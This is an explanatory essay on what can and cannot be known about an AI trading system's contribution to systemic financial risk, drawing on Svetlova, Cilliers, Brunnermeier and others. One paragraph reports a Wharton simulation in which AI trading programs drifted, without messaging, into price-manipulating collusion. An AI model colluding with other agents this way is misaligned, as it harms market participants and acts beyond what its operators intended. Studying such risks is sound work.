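# Morally relevant non-knowledge in complex socio-technical systems

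## Systemic risk and the question of what can be known about it

Morally relevant non-knowledge is the absence of knowledge on a question whose answer would bear on what somebody ought to do or whether they deserve blame. Much of it is ordinary, such as when a landlord who has never had the boiler inspected does not know whether it leaks, but could find out by calling an engineer. Other gaps may be impossible to close. The usual example is how much a single AI system adds to the risk that a whole market breaks down. Ekaterina Svetlova (2022) proposed this example in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, drawing on the ethics of complexity, the view of Paul Cilliers and colleagues that knowledge of complex systems always stays incomplete.

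Suppose an investment firm runs a trading model built with machine learning that sells part of the firm's holdings when market volatility passes a certain level. The model breaks no rule and works as its designers intended. The firm's risk committee asks whether the model makes a market collapse more likely. The firm cannot tell from its own records, because the answer depends on what models other firms are running, and they do not publish that. The market absorbs the sale if this firm sells alone, but if many other firms run models that react to the same signal, they all sell at once, prices drop, volatility rises, and the rise triggers more models with higher thresholds.

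Complying with the law does not answer the committee either. Regulators require firms to respect order limits, to test and monitor their algorithms, and to be able to halt trading in an emergency. Germany also requires firms to tag each trading decision with the number of the algorithm behind it. Svetlova observes that all these duties apply to firms individually, as if every failure of the system were caused by a faulty part. A firm can meet all of them and still add to systemic risk. Some safeguards may even increase that risk when combined. A stop-loss order, which sells automatically once a price falls to a set level, protects its owner, but the sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop-loss order.

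### Systems, emergence and systemic risk

A financial market is a socio-technical system, meaning people, organisations and technology that together produce an outcome. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines the term in nearly the same way, and its examples include an electricity grid and a welfare administration, so the problem is not specific to finance.

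System-level behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions between components and no component shows it alone. A crash is emergent because it consists of many people and programs selling, each for their own reasons. Darius and colleagues put the idea more strongly, writing that the behaviour of the whole "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components". This rules out deducing the behaviour of the whole from the components taken singly, but it leaves open whether someone who also knew all the interactions could do so, and therefore does not make emergent behaviour unknowable.

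Feedback determines whether an emergent pattern stabilises or escalates. In Fromm's classification, which Darius and colleagues adopt, the state of the system in turn affects its components. The system tends towards an equilibrium if this feedback both reinforces and inhibits the components' behaviour, but the process escalates if the feedback only reinforces it, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The volatility-driven sales in the example escalate in this way, at least until buyers appear who consider the lower price a bargain.

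Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system or a large part of it, rather than a single member, fails or stops working properly. The bankruptcy of one fund is not a systemic event if everyone else keeps trading. Darius and colleagues also include events that could seriously damage social values, assets or goods, so their definition covers slow processes such as political polarisation through social media.

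### How AI could add to the risk

Worries about automated trading are older than machine learning. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) note in *Intelligent financial system* that observers linked simple rule-based programs to herding and cascades of selling in the American stock market crash of 1987. According to Svetlova, the newer programs differ in that they find their own strategies. Designers wrote the rules on which programs sold in 1987, whereas a machine-learning program may find that chief executives' tweets predict share prices better than annual reports do, and trade on that without anyone having specified that rule.

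The literature discusses herding more than any other channel. Firms can herd without communicating if they use similar models or similar data. These can spread because a few vendors may supply both, staff take know-how to new employers, and rivals copy algorithms that work. In a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues describe how institutions that rely on the same few models end up holding similar positions, so one shock hits them all. If they have borrowed to buy those positions, they must all sell at once. Rare events make this worse because the models learn from historical data with few extreme losses, and so tend to misjudge such losses in the same way. When news about extreme losses arrives, the institutions all revise their estimates together, possibly before any such loss has occurred.

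Trading systems may also teach themselves to collude or otherwise behave anti-competitively, a possibility that the World Economic Forum imagined and Svetlova takes up. Some evidence of this now exists, though only from a simulation. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that researchers at the Wharton School had AI programs trade with one another. The programs exchanged no messages, yet by responding repeatedly to each other's moves they could drift into a pattern that amounted to manipulating the price, even if nobody intended it. The simulation does not show how readily this would happen in a real market with thousands of participants and a regulator watching.

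Caution can also create systemic risk, even though switching off a program it no longer understands is about the most responsible thing a single firm can do. Users who no longer trust their systems may all switch them off at the same moment, and may then be willing to restart only if the others do. Svetlova quotes this warning from a 2017 report by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. She adds a variant from the World Economic Forum, in which human traders withdraw because they no longer understand the market, and trading programs treat the lack of buyers as a sign of bad sentiment and keep selling at lower prices. Cecchetti and colleagues find such reactions plausible because people are quick to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake.

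Svetlova calls these channels hypotheses that need checking against data. She cites Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, who blamed synchronised losses among AI models for the fall of 16 March 2020, when the major stock indices lost 12 to 13 per cent. This is one expert's interpretation, and the pandemic also gave investors plenty of reason to sell that day. She also cites the official inquiry into a sudden price swing in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014, in which investigators found no clear, single cause even though they had data on individual participants. Investigators of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 also had trouble isolating the role of particular firms.

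The most detailed recent figures on adoption come from Britain, where the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that 86 per cent of the 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. The rise needs careful interpretation because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and the results describe only the firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent have deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy,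 and fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades, even counting planned deployments. 凤凰网 names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

Judging by these numbers, collusion among autonomous AI agents is still mostly a future risk in Britain, although Aldasoro and colleagues note that autonomous programs have long worked in high-frequency trading. Dependence on the same suppliers already exists. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79 per cent of the provider relationships that British firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54 per cent, according to Lewis Silkin's summary. Worldwide, 76 per cent of the industry respondents in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) use models from OpenAI. Sharing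 a supplier does not necessarily lead firms to make the same trades. Most of the uses in that survey are back-office work such as software engineering, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Two banks that write code with the same assistant will not sell the same bonds as a result, but an outage at the supplier would affect both.

The firms know less about these systems than their use of them would suggest. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 per cent of the British firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and that 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The authorities know little more. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses to a survey of its members. Most respondents collect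 data on who uses AI, but few collect data on whether AI makes market movements more correlated, which they would need to assess herding. This gap is at least partly due to the effort and cost of collecting the data, and better reporting could narrow it.

Officials are still growing more concerned. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, had said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England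 warns* is largely about central bankers' fear that investors have overpaid for shares in AI companies. That danger is separate, because such shares could collapse even if humans placed every order.

### Why the risk is a moral matter

A market collapse can harm people who did nothing to make it likelier, which is a reason not to leave traders to take whatever risks they like. Svetlova borrows an example from the philosopher Aaron James, in which a crash in New York or London costs a Spanish farmer his income though he has never bought a share. Those who do most to create systemic risk are usually not those who suffer most from it, and the people with the least means to protect themselves often suffer disproportionately. On this view the wrong, if there is one, begins when somebody exposes the farmer to a danger he did not choose, and that exposure needs justifying even in years when there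 is no crash.

Systemic risk differs from the cases that AI ethics usually treats. When a bank's lending algorithm is biased, it disadvantages a definable group of applicants, and the bank can correct it. Svetlova stresses that systemic risk can build up even when nobody misuses the technology and no algorithm malfunctions. The victims are unknown in advance, and no single program has harmed them.

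This makes it hard to assign responsibility in the usual ways, which connect a person to an outcome through what the person intended, knew and could control. The firm in the example does not intend a collapse and could not prevent one by itself. Knowledge seems the most promising of these connections, because people can often do something about their ignorance, and philosophers writing after the financial crisis of 2008 argued for a duty to inquire. Svetlova accepts that duty but questions how far it extends, since someone might inquire carefully and at length and still not find out.

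### The argument about what nobody can know

Svetlova describes an ethical intermediary, a body above the level of firms that would gather knowledge about the system. It would also investigate what is not known now, what cannot be known in principle, and what will most likely never be known. She groups the last two together without explaining how to tell them apart, but a question that is answerable in principle may never be answered because the records are lost or nobody pays for the study. She then suggests considering "whether it is at all possible" to identify the contribution of an individual AI, or of a single company that uses AI, to systemic risk. She thinks a clear description of the areas where knowledge is not possible would weaken the assumption that more transparency is always the remedy and help define what people can reasonably be expected to know.

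She treats the individual contribution to systemic risk as something to investigate and does not claim to have shown that it is unknowable. She considers it unrealistic to expect the firms that design and use an AI system to know all its connections with other systems, and therefore to estimate how much it adds to the risk. One could accept this and still believe that a regulator with every firm's trading data could produce the estimate. She comes closer to saying that no one could when she summarises earlier work on the ethics of systemic risk, writing that there is no "clearly demonstrable, knowable and quantifiable relationship" between what individual actors do and what follows from it.

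Svetlova does not set her reasoning out in steps. Put in order, and with her open question turned into an assertion so that something follows from it, the argument runs:

1. Knowledge of a complex system is always incomplete.
2. One participant's contribution to systemic risk is among the things that nobody can know.
3. Nobody can have an obligation to know what nobody can know.
4. So duties to know have limits, and somebody should identify those limits.

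The first premise is the general thesis of the ethics of complexity. The second applies that thesis to a particular fact and needs separate support, because knowledge of a market could be incomplete without lacking that fact. "Nobody" must include even a regulator with unlimited data and computing power, since a premise about what firms can find out would leave open whether someone else could find out more. The third premise is an ethical claim that, if true, applies to boilers as much as to markets. Svetlova endorses something close to it when she writes that an agent is not culpable for failing to acquire knowledge that is unavailable.

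The firm with the volatility model can ask its vendor how many other clients use the same model, and it can check whether its selling signal is common and how the model would have behaved in past crises. The argument does not excuse it from doing so. But if the second premise is true, no one could answer the risk committee's question, and the firm does no wrong by lacking the answer. If the premise is false, the question can be answered, and the firm, or somebody with better data, may have a duty to find the answer.

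## Kinds of non-knowledge, and what makes some of it impossible to remove

The investment firm in the example does not know how much its trading model adds to the risk of a market collapse. What the firm should do depends on why it does not know. It might be able to find out with data from other firms or with a faster computer, or it might be impossible for anyone to find out.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

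Non-knowledge differs from error. A risk committee that knows it does not know whether its model is harmless can at least decide whether to investigate, while one that wrongly believes the model is harmless sees no reason to.

The wording of the question matters, because people can know the answer to one question but not to a closely related one. Someone who throws a fair die knows that the chance of a six is one in six, but not whether the next throw will be a six. Hansson points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) that risk always involves some lack of knowledge, since people certain that a factory would explode would have no reason to talk about the risk of an explosion.

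Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, distinguish risk, uncertainty and ignorance with the example of a man who bets on horses. He faces risk when he can list the runners and judge how likely each is to win. He faces uncertainty when he knows the weather could stop the racing but has no probability for it. He is ignorant, in their sense, of a possibility that has never occurred to him, such as arriving to find a shopping mall where the racecourse used to be.

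The sociologist Brian Wynne draws nearly the same distinctions for environmental policy, introduced in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and restated in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (2019), where PP stands for the precautionary principle. Under risk, people know both the probability p of a harmful effect and its size C, and can multiply them (R = p·C). Under uncertainty, they may know the possible effects but not how likely they are. Under ignorance, they are unaware of some important effects, so they do not know which questions to ask. Wynne also describes indeterminacy, in which a causal chain is still open because the result depends on what people have yet to do. How much the firm's model will add to systemic risk next year is partly indeterminate, because it depends on which models other firms will have bought by then.

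The committee's question mostly falls under uncertainty. The committee knows what a market collapse is and how its model could contribute to one, but has no probability for it. Because Faber and colleagues accept subjective probabilities, writing "two per cent" in the minutes would technically turn the uncertainty into risk, although the committee would have learned nothing. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) requires the probability to be meaningful, and uses the term "severe uncertainty" for cases where nobody can supply such a probability. Its main example is general-purpose AI. Anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is unclear how to assign this a probability before the model is in wide use. Wide use would presumably supply some of the missing evidence, so severe uncertainty need not last.

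Ignorance in Wynne's sense is harder to deal with, because nobody can describe what is unknown about a question nobody has thought of. Any list of what people do not know about a market will leave out the dangers that never occurred to the people who wrote the list.

### Ignorance that research can remove, and ignorance that it cannot

Faber and colleagues first classify ignorance by whether people are aware of it. Ignorance is closed when people fail to notice it or prefer not to. Their examples include the confident statements about reactor safety made before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Whether people are to blame for deliberately avoiding knowledge is a separate question. Ignorance becomes open once people acknowledge it, and they can then ask whether it is reducible.

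Reducible ignorance is personal if the information already exists in the society, as when a household keeps drinking water from lead pipes because it doesn't know the danger that others know about. It is communal if nobody has the information yet, so reducing it takes research. Scientists reduced communal ignorance about the cause of malaria by testing the suspicion that mosquitoes transmit it.

Irreducible ignorance can come from the world or from the way people think about it. Faber and colleagues name two sources in the world, chaos and novelty. A biologist who knows an organism's genes can often predict how it will develop, but not what new genes evolution will produce. Likewise, studying an economy's present technologies, laws and habits does not reveal what will replace them. Trading programs that find their own strategies probably add this kind of novelty to a market. This limits what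 anyone can say about the market in ten years more than what they can say about it next week.

Faber and colleagues list three limits on the side of thought: the ambiguity of ordinary language, the fact that experience can refute a theory's basic assumptions but never prove them, and Gödel's theorem of 1931. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. These limits exist, but they are too general to help with systemic risk, because they apply equally to the engineering of bridges, about which people know a great deal. Gödel's theorem does not show that any interesting question about a market is undecidable, and a statement that one set of axioms leaves open may follow from a stronger set. Faber and colleagues mention that Fermat's Last Theorem was often guessed to be undecidable,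 but Andrew Wiles proved it a few years after their article appeared.

That episode supports a warning by Faber and colleagues in the same article. They hold that nobody can classify ignorance as reducible until it is gone, and that until then we should honestly call it "uncertain" unless there is good reason to think it irreducible. This goes too far, because people often know how to answer a question before they have answered it. The landlord with the uninspected boiler knows that an engineer could tell him whether it leaks. The warning does fit questions that nobody has a method for answering, which may include how much a single firm contributes to systemic risk. Showing that such a question is unanswerable takes an argument for why every attempt must fail, however many attempts have already failed.

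The classification also makes ignorance look more static than it is. In *The unknown in process*, Gross (2007) describes how different kinds of unknowns affect one another and change over time, using large ecological design projects as examples. He complains that many classifications branch like trees and leave out the connections between the branches. Financial regulation is a plausible example of such a connection. A regulator who collects data on herding closes one gap, but may discover a kind of interaction that nobody had suspected, which raises a new question.

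### Why an answer may be out of reach

The answer to a question is unknowable in principle if nobody could find it, however much effort, data or computing power they used. Few of the usual obstacles to knowledge make an answer unknowable in this sense.

Some things are unknown because nobody kept a record of them. In a review of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's book *Ignorance*, van Woudenberg gives the example of what Caesar had for breakfast on the Ides of March. He calls such ignorance contingent, because the information could in principle still turn up. A trading firm that overwrites its model every night creates the same kind of gap, since no investigator can later run the version that was trading on the day of a crash. Once every copy is gone, the loss may be permanent. But keeping a copy would have been easy, so the firm cannot treat the gap as unavoidable, and any duty the firm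 had was to keep records beforehand.

Computation can be infeasible even with complete data. Suppose a regulator holds one model from each of the 196 firms that responded to the British survey and wants to simulate the market with every possible combination of models switched on or off. There are 2¹⁹⁶ combinations, or about 10⁵⁹. A computer that simulated a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁴¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The obstacle is still practical in the sense used here, because unlimited computing power would remove it. A random sample of a few thousand combinations could give a useful estimate, although computer scientists have proved that some questions about financial networks are hard even to approximate.

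Mathematicians have also shown that certain problems have no general algorithm. For example, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This is a limit in principle, but it does not prevent someone from showing that a particular trading program stops at the close of business.

Small errors of measurement can grow until they swamp a forecast, which is the difficulty with chaotic systems. If the initial error is δ₀ and errors grow at the rate λ, the error after a time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ, which happens after about

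T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

The time over which a forecast stays useful grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurement extends it little. If errors in a market forecast double every ten minutes, and the initial error is a millionth of what is tolerable, the forecast is good for about 200 minutes. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 100 minutes.

Faber and colleagues overstate the limit when they conclude that people may know everything about what drives such a system and still be unable in principle to calculate even a reasonable approximation of its behaviour. The forecaster can still predict 200 minutes ahead, and for any later moment some finite accuracy in her data would be enough. An observer with exact data could forecast a system without randomness, but human beings will never have exact data, so for them the limit on long forecasts is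 severe and permanent. It applies more to particular events than to frequencies. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they know which months are usually wet. Similarly, someone who cannot predict the date of the next crash in a chaotic market might still be able to estimate whether a certain type of model makes crashes more common. Whether markets are chaotic in this technical sense is also unsettled, and Faber and colleagues say only that interactions between economies and ecosystems may be.

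The system may also react to being studied. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, discusses the best-known version of this problem in economics, the Lucas critique. When a policy changes, people adjust their behaviour, so the relationships that economists estimated under the old policy no longer hold as estimated. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than humans. If a regulator published a list of the trading models most likely to amplify a crash, the owners would alter their models and rivals would trade against them, so the list would soon be wrong.

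A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions and publish a figure that stays correct after everyone has responded to it. This is logically impossible when a trader reads every forecast of what she will do and then does the opposite. But her reaction rules out only knowledge that the forecaster announces. A forecaster who studied the market without disturbing it and kept the forecast secret could still be right.

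Finally, a question may have no single answer. Suppose two firms sell heavily on the same afternoon and the market crashes, though it would have absorbed either sale alone. An investigator who knew every fact about that afternoon still could not say what percentage of the crash each firm caused until somebody chose a rule for dividing it. This obstacle does hold in principle, since no data or computer would help. Strictly speaking, though, the investigator isn't missing any fact. She needs to decide what the question means, and once she has, answering it may be quite easy. Anyone who infers from such a case that some deep fact about the crash is hidden has confused a vague question with an unanswerable one.

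### Limits that depend on where someone stands

The firm cannot see its rivals' models, but a regulator with the right powers can demand them, so this part of the firm's ignorance comes only from its position in the market.

Some limits on what people can know from their own position come from logic and have nothing to do with access. *Ignorance of ignorance* (*Synthese*, 2018) concludes that, under quite plausible assumptions, nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance, which is ignorance of one's own ignorance. For example, if a trader does not know that a rival has copied her model, and does not know that she lacks this knowledge, she cannot know both facts about herself, because knowing the first would make the second false. A colleague can know both without contradiction.

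It is hard to observe a market from outside, because traders watch the regulators who watch them and change their behaviour in response. A regulator can avoid this for a while by keeping an estimate secret, but it is hard to act on the estimate without revealing something about it. An imaginary observer who saw everything and influenced nothing would not have this problem. If that observer could answer a question, the question is knowable in principle.

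Moral duties, however, fall on actual people. To excuse everyone from knowing a model's contribution to systemic risk, it might be enough to show that no firm, regulator or researcher could discover it from any position they could really occupy. This claim is weaker than the claim that no one at all could know it, and easier to defend, but it still requires a separate argument for each position.

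### Knowledge that exists in pieces

Sometimes people collectively have all the relevant knowledge, but no one person has enough of it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes this condition in software companies. A developer knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. A manager knows who the users are and what could happen to them if somebody saw the data. Judging whether the delay is acceptable requires knowing both.

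Gogoll starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among people who know their own local circumstances. Prices solve part of the problem by passing on information about scarcity in compressed form. Gogoll finds nothing comparable for ethically relevant knowledge, and he adds two further obstacles. The developer may regard the 72 hours as a purely technical trade-off and never notice that it concerns privacy. If she does notice, her colleagues may discount what she says because they see her as an expert on code, not ethics. Gogoll therefore argues that ethics training or a review board alone will fail, since each addresses only one obstacle. His argument is theoretical, supported by other people's studies of software teams. It explains how such gaps could persist but does not measure how often they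 do.

Financial markets have similar gaps, although Gogoll does not discuss them. Each firm knows the level of volatility at which its own model will sell, but not how many other firms have chosen the same level, and prices may not reveal this until the selling starts. A regulator could find out by collecting the thresholds and counting them. This kind of gap fits awkwardly into the scheme of Faber and colleagues, in which personal ignorance ends when someone looks up available information and communal ignorance ends through scientific research. Here, people have to hand over what they know and somebody has to put it together. They may not be able to hand over all of it, because, as Gogoll stresses, much local knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it fully. A trader may be unable to write down when she would override her model, in which case even a complete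 file of thresholds would not include that information.

### When missing knowledge matters morally

Most of what people do not know about a trading model has no moral importance. To find the part that does, one can ask whether knowing it would change what someone ought to do or whether someone is to blame. Svetlova and van Elst (2015) use a related idea in *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics*, concentrating on possible events that a decision maker would have to consider because they would affect the consequences of a choice. This covers choices but not blame, which people usually assign afterwards.

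The vendor of the volatility model could tell the firm how many other clients use it, and that number matters to the firm. If there are two, the firm may be able to leave its settings alone, but if there are two hundred, it ought to consider selling more slowly.

Whether a gap in knowledge is morally relevant depends on who is asking and when. If nobody wrote down the random number from which the model's training started, the firm may never recover it, but knowing it would not normally change what anyone should do. It could become important after a crash if investigators had to rebuild the model exactly.

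Whether the model worsened last month's crash could affect whether the firm should keep using it, and perhaps whether the firm owes anything to people who lost money. The effect on blame is less direct, since blame also depends on what the firm could have known before the crash.

Even if nobody can know exactly how much the model adds to the probability of a collapse next year, the firm may still know enough to decide what it morally ought to do. Suppose it ought to withdraw the model if the model adds more than one percentage point to the yearly probability. If the evidence shows that the figure is between a thousandth and a hundredth of a point, every value in that range leads to the same decision, so the remaining ignorance doesn't affect what the firm should do, even if it is impossible to remove. If the evidence allows anything from zero to five points, the ignorance does matter, but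 the firm still needs to know only which side of the threshold the figure is on.

### Two accounts of ignorance about AI in finance

Machine learning could create new non-knowledge by making each trading system harder to understand. Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) investigated this in *The end of theory?* through 22 interviews and informal conversations at industry events, 75 hours in all. They spoke to people in investment, commercial and central banking, credit services and financial analysis. They focus mainly on causal ignorance, meaning that users know which factors go with a prediction but not why.

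Several of the professionals said they had dealt with this problem by using explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input influenced a model's output. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree that the tools solve it, because they work from correlations. One interviewee described models that predict whether borrowers will default. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down may learn that "length of employment" counted, but not whether she had been in her job for too long or too short a time. She has to imagine the connection, perhaps that a long stay suggests her salary will not rise, or that a short one suggests she may lose the job.

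Two questions are mixed together here. The first is how the model treats length of employment, which the bank could find out by submitting the same application several times with different lengths and comparing the scores. The second is why people with a certain length of employment default more often, and whether they would still do so if the labour market changed. Comparing scores would not answer the second question, and only that question needs a theory of how borrowers behave. Svetlova and Arnoldi mean this second question when they connect causal ignorance with the absence of theory.

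Svetlova and Arnoldi's evidence suggests that ignorance in AI-driven finance is a present limit, although they call it "inherent and unavoidable". They write that firms have not achieved causal understanding "at this point", and that research on causal machine learning is progressing although financial institutions hardly use it. Some of the ignorance comes from how firms organise their work. At one investment bank, the AI developers worked in a separate unit from the staff trained in financial modelling. One developer at a large investment bank had never studied finance and knew none of its traditional models. Other interviewees did combine AI with theory. Some, for instance, chose factors from published research on share prices and used AI only to group them. Svetlova and Arnoldi expect this to remain rare, partly because it takes time and money. If so, much causal ignorance is of the kind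 that would take too much time and money to remove. They also repeat a claim from earlier literature that AI might destabilise markets in "fundamentally unpredictable" ways, which their interviews about how people use individual models could not establish.

Brunnermeier examines what happens when AI agents understand people better than people understand the agents. Economists usually assume that traders who know different facts can still describe the world to one another in the same terms. When this assumption fails in one direction, he calls it asymmetric understanding. An AI agent that has learned from vast amounts of human writing can anticipate how people will respond, but people have no concepts that fit how the agent decides, so they systematically misread it.

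His definition of understanding is relative to a question. The question specifies a quantity a that someone wants to determine, the set of interventions I under which the answer must remain valid, and a tolerance ε. A person's representation of the world, M, amounts to understanding if, for every correct and more detailed representation M′ and every intervention i in I,

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε.

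This means that further correct detail would not change the answer by more than the tolerance. In this sense, doctors understood enough about aspirin to prescribe it from 1899, although nobody explained how it worked until 1971, because the explanation did not change how they used it. Studying aspirin also does not change its effects, whereas a trading agent may adapt when people study it.

For the risk committee, the quantity in the definition is how much the model adds to the probability of a collapse. The interventions include switching the model off and other firms adopting it, and the tolerance can be as wide as the decision allows. The committee does not need to know how every program in the market works if a rougher picture gives the same answer under all those interventions. It can never be certain that its picture is good enough, though, because under Brunnermeier's criterion a new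 detail can refute a claim to understanding but nothing can verify one conclusively.

Brunnermeier's analysis supports a weaker claim than the one in his introduction, where he writes that people cannot interpret the AI's decision rule "even in principle". He later explains that asymmetric understanding lasts only as long as the rule remains non-explainable in practice. Engineers can already record everything that happens inside a neural network, but they often lack a reliable way to explain from that record why it made a complex decision. Researchers have recovered some recognisable features from large models. Brunnermeier also calls his scenario extreme and speculative, and leaves it to future research to find where asymmetric understanding occurs and measure it.

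His main illustration is a case in which the asymmetry ended. In March 2016, in the second game of a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a thirty-seventh move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. They later worked out why it was strong. An explanation that came so late might be of little use to a trader or a central bank, since the agent could have moved on to another strategy by the time anyone understood the first. People could then remain behind indefinitely, even though they could eventually understand each strategy.

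## The argument from complexity that knowledge stays incomplete

The premise that knowledge of a complex system is always incomplete comes from the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers (1956–2011). According to *Modesty is a Virtue*, a tribute in Theory, Culture & Society, he worked as an electrical engineer before he turned to philosophy. He founded a centre for the study of complexity at Stellenbosch with the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. If his argument is sound, neither the investment firm's risk committee nor any regulator will ever have a full account of the market. But Cilliers did not claim that they therefore cannot know how much the firm's trading model adds to the risk of a collapse, which is the one number the committee asked for.

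### Complicated and complex systems

In *What can we learn from a theory of complexity?* (2000), Cilliers calls a jumbo jet complicated and mayonnaise complex. A complicated system may have a vast number of parts, but people can model it accurately, at least in principle. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) adds that engineers can take apart and reassemble an airliner, and could describe it fully even if no single engineer understood all of it. Cilliers does not explain the mayonnaise example, but presumably he means that nobody can recover the egg and oil by reversing the recipe.

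The same object can be complicated or complex, depending on what one counts as part of the system. According to Dekker and colleagues, an airliner becomes complex once airlines fly it with tired crews who trained in different countries and differ in how readily they contradict a captain. Likewise, a trading program running on recorded prices is at most complicated, but it becomes complex in a live market, where other traders react to its orders and it reacts to theirs.

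Woermann, Human and Preiser, in *General complexity*, treat complicated and complex problems as different in kind. In their view, people can solve complicated problems but can only transform complex ones. Cilliers was less strict. He sympathized with the suggestion that "complex" is merely a word for what people cannot yet model, and he allowed that a complex system might be just an extremely complicated one, which somebody could model in principle, though perhaps never in practice. On this reading, the first premise describes a limit on human beings and might not hold for an observer with unlimited data and computing power.

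### Why every model leaves something out

The argument starts from the premise that each component of a complex system responds only to the information that reaches it, and none contains a representation of the whole system. By itself, this premise limits what participants can know, such as a firm that cannot see its rivals' models, but not what a regulator can know if it can demand those models.

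The components also interact nonlinearly. If sales affected the price in a linear way, the effect of two sales together would be the sum of their separate effects:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

If the effects of share sales simply added up, an analyst could study each seller alone and sum the results. But suppose that one sale of ten million shares lowers the price by 1 per cent, whoever makes it, while two such sales on the same day push the price low enough to trigger stop-loss orders, and it falls by 6 per cent in total. The additional four percentage points come from the combination, so an analyst who studied the sellers one at a time would miss them.

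Cilliers infers from this failure of addition that complexity is incompressible, meaning that no description simpler than the system itself captures everything that may matter. Nonlinearity alone does not establish this, because some nonlinear rules fit on one line and still generate very irregular behaviour. A counting argument supports it better. A market of twenty programs, each either selling or holding, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. A report that gives only the number of sellers has 21 possible entries, and 184,756 different states produce the entry "ten". Any report with fewer possible entries than the market has states must give the same entry for some different states. Whether this does any harm depends on what the reader wants to know. If every seller sells the same amount, the number of sellers determines the total volume of selling exactly.

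A real market has no fixed list of members, and it is open to outside events such as wars, harvests and tax changes, each of which has causes of its own. Such systems also have a history, which Dekker and colleagues illustrate with a Singapore Airlines crew who tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A taxiway light had burnt out. Taiwan is outside the United Nations, and therefore outside the formal reach of the international rules on airport lighting, for reasons that go back to the conflict between Mao's communists and the Nationalists. An investigator could reasonably stop well before Mao, but she would have to choose where, because the system has no stopping point of its own.

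A modeller therefore has to select, because a model that reproduced everything would be a second market, as hard to understand as the first. In *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism*, Cilliers (2005) adds the step most important to the argument, which is that whatever the modeller leaves out still interacts nonlinearly with what she keeps, so she cannot predict what difference the omission will make. Something that looked negligible may turn out to be decisive. Dekker and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003. NASA had gradually come to treat debris strikes on the shuttle as a maintenance issue, a decision that looked much like tens of thousands of others.

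This step is right that nobody can be certain beforehand which omissions matter, but it underestimates how much evidence people can get. After the *Columbia* accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at part of a shuttle wing and broke a hole in it, a test that NASA could have run earlier. A modeller can likewise put a neglected factor back into her model to see whether the answer changes, or check the model against data she did not use to build it. Neither check covers factors she never thought of. But people have good reason to rely on many models of complex systems, and they would have none if nobody could judge the importance of an omission beforehand at all.

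In *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely*, Cilliers thinks the limit would remain even with a perfect simulation. He reserves the word "knowledge" for information that a person has interpreted, and he holds that interpreting always simplifies. A regulator with an exact replica of the market on her computer would still not know the market completely in this sense. But she could run the replica a thousand times with the firm's model and a thousand times without it, count the crashes, and report the counts to the committee, though she might not understand why they differed.

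### Choosing what to leave out

A modeller who cannot include everything, and cannot prove that her selection is the right one, has to make a choice. Cilliers calls such choices ethical, by which he means only that science or calculation cannot fully justify them. He still wants people to calculate as much as they can, and counts this as the first part of their responsibility. But he rejects the excuse "Don't blame me, the genetic algorithm said we should sell!" because calculation will not settle the whole decision, and people remain responsible for it.

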